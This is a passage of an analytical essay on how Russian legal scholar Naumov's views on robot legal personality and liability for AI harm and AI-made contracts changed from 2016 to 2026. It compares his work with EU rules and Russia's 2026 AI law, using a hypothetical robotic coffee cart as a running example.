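Parliament moved away from the idea in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, which stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. The reason, which Naumov and colleagues also reported in 2021, was that the harm AI systems cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Parliament asked for liability without fault for operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance, and for fault-based liability for other systems. It proposed capping compensation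 for death or injury from a high-risk system at two million euros, many times the pedestrian's loss in the example.

The Commission did not adopt that scheme. In September 2022 it proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A companion proposal on defective products became law as Directive 2024/2853. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

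The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product, even if it isn't part of a physical machine. It also addresses two problems that the Russian draft left open. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer, whereas a pedestrian under the Russian draft might have had to pursue a foreign company.

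None of this would help the coffee roaster, because the directive does not cover a business's unpaid invoices. It entitles individuals to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally.

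## How Naumov's position changed between 2017 and 2026

Naumov does not explicitly retract the robot-agent idea in his known writings up to 2026. He and his co-authors stopped developing it and turned to safety rules, then to which people should be responsible for what AI systems do. Part of this change is a change of subject, because Grishin Robotics had commissioned amendments to the Civil Code and the later projects had other aims. Naumov also wrote most of these texts with colleagues, so a new emphasis may not have started with him.

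Naumov started from a more cautious position than the existence of a draft law suggests. When he and Arkhipov published the draft in 2017, they wrote that robots' legal personality was probably not yet a pressing practical question. They thought it worth studying anyway, both to let legal theory get ahead of the technology and because parts of the question might already have practical uses. They were still revising the draft and were also writing a separate robotics statute. Later texts that postpone the question are consistent with this 2017 position.

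### The Model Convention of November 2017

Early in 2017 Naumov and Andrey Neznamov, a colleague at Dentons, started Robopravo, a non-profit research centre on the regulation of robots and AI. That November the centre's digest published their *Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Neznamov and Naumov, 2017). Any country or professional community could use its 42 articles as a basis for common rules, and developers and owners could follow them voluntarily in the meantime. A representative of the centre told the news outlet RBC that Grishin's draft had prompted the convention, but that the two texts hardly overlapped.

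They do overlap in Article 29, "Robots as subjects of law". It lets robots take part in civil commerce as independent persons, and even own other robots, if the applicable law expressly provides for it. Neznamov and Naumov neither recommend such a law nor advise against one. Article 29 would make little practical difference, since robots would have this status only where another law already granted it. The article has no register, no separate property and no rule on what the owner owes, but it keeps one of the riskier features of the 2016 draft by allowing robots to own other robots.

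The other articles place responsibility on people. Article 1 lists those who take part in creating and using robots, including researchers, investors, owners, operators and public authorities, but not robots themselves. Article 28 makes a robot's creators responsible for compliance with the rules on how it functions, along with anyone else whose actions can affect compliance, unless the law or the circumstances indicate otherwise. This is an early version of the idea, central to Naumov's later work, that liability should fall on whoever has control.

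Most of the convention is about safety. Its main rules include the following:

- People must not face a greater risk to life or health from a process that uses robots than from the same process without them (Article 9).
- Robots must constantly record their operating conditions and everything they do, in a "black box" open to the people responsible for them and to the competent authorities (Article 16).
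- Robots that physically interact with people, and that no human directly controls, must have a "red button" for immediate or emergency shutdown (Article 17).
- Developers, researchers and investors must presume that an AI technology is dangerous until someone proves otherwise (Article 31).

Some of these rules fill gaps in the 2016 draft. The draft gave no baseline for judging whether a robot's autonomy makes harm more likely, and Article 9 uses the same activity without the robot. The draft also banned harmful functions with no exception for self-defence, whereas Article 8 lets a "rational robot" cause harm if that is necessary to prevent something worse. If Olga's coffee cart hit a pedestrian, the black box would also help show whether the cart, its maker or a careless setting was to blame.

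Other rules are less well thought out. Article 13 counts highly automated vehicles among the robots of increased danger. Article 14 requires another human's direct control whenever such a robot, because of its design and purpose, may have a negative effect on a person. Read literally, this could require a driver or remote operator for every self-driving car. Neznamov and Naumov may have been thinking of weapons and surgical robots, which cut or injure people by design.

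The convention is weak evidence that Naumov had changed his mind about the robot-agent. He and Neznamov were writing safety rules for many countries, and it made sense to leave legal personality to each country's legislators.

### Postponing the question in 2018

Naumov returned to legal status in May 2018, in the slides for a university lecture, *Challenges to Law in the Age of the Digital Economy* (Naumov, 2018). He asked whether a robot is a thing, whether an owner could reclaim a "smart" robot from someone else as they could a bicycle, and what should happen if a robot ends up with no owner and nobody in control. He left these questions open. He classed the legal personality of "strong" AI (AI with general abilities) as a problem of the future, adding "nearest" in brackets with a question mark.

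The same slides call the draft the start of a discussion and describe the robot-agent as movable property with limited legal personality. That description is accurate, because Olga would own the cart even while it traded in its own name. Naumov therefore does not treat a machine's status as property as ruling out some legal capacity, which matters when reading his later work, where he classes AI as a kind of technology.

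Later that year Dentons carried out a study of robotics law for the Russian government's Digital Economy programme. Naumov summarised it in a set of slides, *A Challenge to Law in the Digital Transformation of Society*, which date from 14 December 2018, although the year on the cover is 2014. Eight authors, with three outside experts, spent three months on the study and covered 50 jurisdictions. They concluded that Russia needed targeted amendments and a framework law on robotics and AI, but no radical change to its legal institutions.

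The Dentons team divided the legislative work into three stages. The last, five or more years away, would "potentially" include a discussion of special legal status for some robots and AI systems. The team said the priorities could change if the technology developed faster than expected.

This was more cautious than his 2017 position, since Naumov was now presenting advice to the government that gave the question lower priority than almost everything else. But he had not dropped the robot-agent. The same slides quote its definition in full and credit it to Arkhipov and him. He could consistently think the idea worth debating and still advise the government not to enact it yet.

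### The status of AI in the 2021 report

The report that Naumov's team wrote for the Higher School of Economics in 2021 is the most detailed source for his later views. However, he led the team with S. A. Chekhovskaya, A. Yu. Braginets and A. V. Mayorov, and much of the text reviews other people's research.

The team makes legal status depend mainly on whether an AI system has a will and interests of its own. If it does, they think the law should treat it as an independent subject of liability. If it has neither, the law can treat it as an agent, by which they mean a technical intermediary through which people deal with one another. People can approve an agent's actions beforehand or afterwards, but they cannot intervene while it is working.

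The 2021 test is stricter than the one in the 2016 draft, which did not require anyone to show that a robot-agent had a will. Olga's cart could have qualified as a robot-agent under the draft, but under the 2021 test it would be an agent only in the sense of a tool that acts for her. The team soften the test by conceding that will and interest do not always distinguish subjects from objects, and say only that liability rules usually require them.

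They also do not rule out the law recognising an AI system as a subject. In that case, its creator or owner could bear subsidiary liability, which means paying what the system could not. This would have solved the coffee roaster's problem, since Olga would owe the 300,000 roubles that the cart could not pay. So even in 2021 the team was considering a form of legal personality for machines that protected creditors better than the robot-agent did.

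Elsewhere in the report they call it inexpedient "at this stage" to give AI systems legal personality. They are discussing criminal liability, and their reason is that criminal law is built around human beings. Under Russian law even a company cannot commit a crime, so a robot-agent modelled on a company could not have committed one either. The passage therefore does not reject the robot-agent, and Arkhipov and Naumov could have agreed with it in 2016.

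### Who pays for harm in the 2021 report

When the team turn to liability for harm, they assume that AI is an object. Their first principle is that "traditional" subjects of law, in effect human beings and legal entities, must answer for the harm that AI systems cause. They then divide responsibility among those subjects:

- The main responsibility falls on whoever bears the risk of operating the system or benefits directly from using it.
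- Liability grows with control. A developer with more control over a working system than its owner or manufacturer should bear more of the liability.
- A high degree of autonomy does not reduce the liability of developers and manufacturers.
- The system must keep data that can show what caused an incident. If nobody can get at the data, the doubt counts in the victim's favour.
- Whoever controls the use of the system on a permanent basis must insure it.

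If the cart injures a pedestrian, Olga is liable first because she runs the cart and profits from it. If the developer changes the cart's behaviour through remote updates that she can neither refuse nor inspect, part of the liability should move to the developer. If the cart's records are missing, the pedestrian gets the benefit of the doubt. The 2016 draft, by contrast, would have let Olga escape liability by proving that the developer or manufacturer was responsible.

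This scheme's weakness is that control has no obvious unit of measurement. Olga chooses where the cart goes, the developer decides how it recognises people, and the pedestrian may walk out from behind a tree. A court could hardly say that Olga had 40 per cent of the control. The team recognise part of the problem when they write that the more complicated the relations among the people involved, the harder it is to identify one person at fault, and that a victim should not have to do so every time.

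They propose compulsory insurance, so that the insurer would pay the pedestrian first and the businesses could argue about their shares later. They would require it before an AI system goes on the market, but only in fields with a high risk of damage, because a general requirement would raise costs too much. They also recommend a compensation fund for people who are entitled to compensation but cannot get it in practice.

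This would leave some victims exposed. A slow coffee cart might not count as high-risk, and the pedestrian would then depend on Olga's own money. The team would also cap insurance payouts, because insurers have no claims history from which to calculate premiums. With a cap of 500,000 roubles, the pedestrian would have to pursue Olga or another responsible person for the remaining 300,000. The cap would limit only the insurer's payment, whereas a robot-agent's separate property was meant to limit the debt itself.

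The 2021 scheme's rules on injuries differ from the draft's less than it may seem. The draft already made the possessor of a dangerous robot liable without fault and without a limit. The 2021 scheme added insurance and rules of evidence, and left out the possibility that the possessor might be another machine.

### Who is bound by an AI system's contracts

The larger change concerns contracts. Naumov and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they were working out the rules in advance, because autonomous AI systems did not yet take part in civil commerce. They warned that without special provisions, people would bring many lawsuits to undo contracts made by AI, which would discourage the use of AI.

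Russian courts had already disagreed about much simpler software. In 2019 two district courts in Volgograd heard similar disputes over goods that a website had offered at a mistaken price, such as one rouble. One court found no contract because the seller had not intended to sell at that price. The other presumed that the seller did intend to make the contract and enforced it. Courts were firmer with banks whose programs let customers overdraw by mistake, holding that a software error is not force majeure and that a bank cannot use a contract term to disclaim fault for one.

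The team distinguishes contracts that a person makes with the help of AI from contracts that an AI system makes independently. The first kind needs no new law, because a system that is not fully autonomous counts as a tool people use in their contractual relations. For the second kind, the team proposes that people who start using the system accept the terms of the contracts it will make. Everyone involved must know that they are dealing with AI, be able to leave the arrangement quickly, and be warned before they can no longer withdraw. The system would also log its operations continuously, so a court could later reconstruct how it reached a deal.

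Under this rule Olga is the party to the contract with the roaster and owes the full 800,000 roubles, whereas under the draft the cart was the party and liability was limited to its assets. The same question has a different answer under each text, which is the best evidence that Naumov changed his position and not just his subject.

The 2021 proposal still resembles the draft's rule for ordinary robots, which treated a robot's actions as those of its possessor. But it drops the exception for robot-agents and covers programs without a body, which the draft left out.

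Olga may consent in advance to the cart buying beans at varying prices, but it is a stretch to claim that she also consented to an order for forty tonnes. The team say that the parties to a dispute should have access to data on what the system was programmed to do. This would help if the order broke a limit that Olga had set, but it would help less if the system had learned from experience to place such orders.

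### AI as an information system

Naumov wrote about legal definitions of AI with Gulfia Kamalova of Udmurt State University in 2020 and again in 2025. In the 2025 paper, *On the Discussion Regarding the Legal Conceptual Framework*, they argue that the law should understand AI as a type of information system with certain characteristics. They regard autonomy, self-learning and the collection and assessment of digital data as secondary characteristics, but still relevant to regulation.

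This differs from the 2016 draft, which defined a robot partly by its lack of full human control. The change also makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible. Russia's law on information defines the operator of an information system as a citizen or a legal entity, so a system of this kind normally has a person or organization operating it.

But defining AI does not settle its legal status. The draft defined a robot as a device but still gave some robots limited legal capacity, and a legislator could do the same for some information systems. Naumov and Kamalova call autonomy legally significant, which leaves room for special rules on highly autonomous systems. These rules might concern safety, liability or, in principle, legal personality. The five years that the Dentons team had set before any discussion of special status ended at the close of 2023, but the conclusions in the abstract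 of the 2025 article do not mention special status. Naumov seems to have lost interest in the robot-agent, though he may not consider it a mistake.

### The Russian bills of 2026

A working group of the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament, has drafted a law on the safe use of AI systems. *Ten Ideas for a Draft Law on Safe Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, an article dated 28 May 2026, explains the thinking behind the draft. According to the abstract, the ideas include a right to opt out of AI technologies, measures to build trust in them, and a growing set of laws for particular sectors. The abstract does not mention legal personality.

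Naumov's part in the draft and the article is unconfirmed. The abstract credits the working group without naming its members. Naumov wrote or co-wrote the first three works in the reading list, one of which is about the Model Convention. The right to opt out also resembles Article 32 of the convention, which requires a person's informed consent to any interaction with AI. These links show that the article draws on his work, but not that he wrote it or the draft.

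The law that Russia passed came from a different text. On 18 March 2026 the digital ministry published a bill to regulate AI and, according to the law firm KKMP (2026), invited comments until 15 April. According to the law firm summary *Russia Unveils New AI Bill* (mv.legal), the first version made everyone involved with an AI system liable for harm in proportion to their fault. Developers, operators and service owners would be responsible for the system's results if they knew or should have known of the possible harm, unless they proved they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it.

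Like the 2021 report, this divides liability among people, but fault and control are different measures. Olga may control her cart closely, maintain it perfectly and still injure someone. She would be liable under a rule based on control but might not be under one based on fault.

The liability provisions did not last. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Presidential Council on civil legislation criticised the first version. By June, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), the drafters had left responsibility for the results of neural networks to later regulations. The Duma adopted the reworked framework bill on 8 July. The newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported on 26 July that President Putin had signed the law, and the trade site ProfiCinema (2026) reported that it would take effect on 1 September.

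The law's central definition treats AI as an object. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law defines a large foundational model as a computer program with at least a billion parameters that performs many intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a person's and works towards goals set by a person. The Civil Code already protects computer programs as intellectual property. The definition does not obviously allow for a robot-agent, though parliament could still provide for one by amending the Code.

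The future of the safe-AI draft is less clear. Senator Artem Sheikin told the broadcaster Vesti (2026) in July that a Federation Council section on AI had been working on regulation for five years. He said Parliament had adopted some of its initiatives and had put off others or left them to government regulations. Until new liability rules appear, a Russian court deciding who pays for an accident like the one with Olga's cart will have to rely mainly on the Civil Code, which Arkhipov and Naumov set out to amend in 2016.
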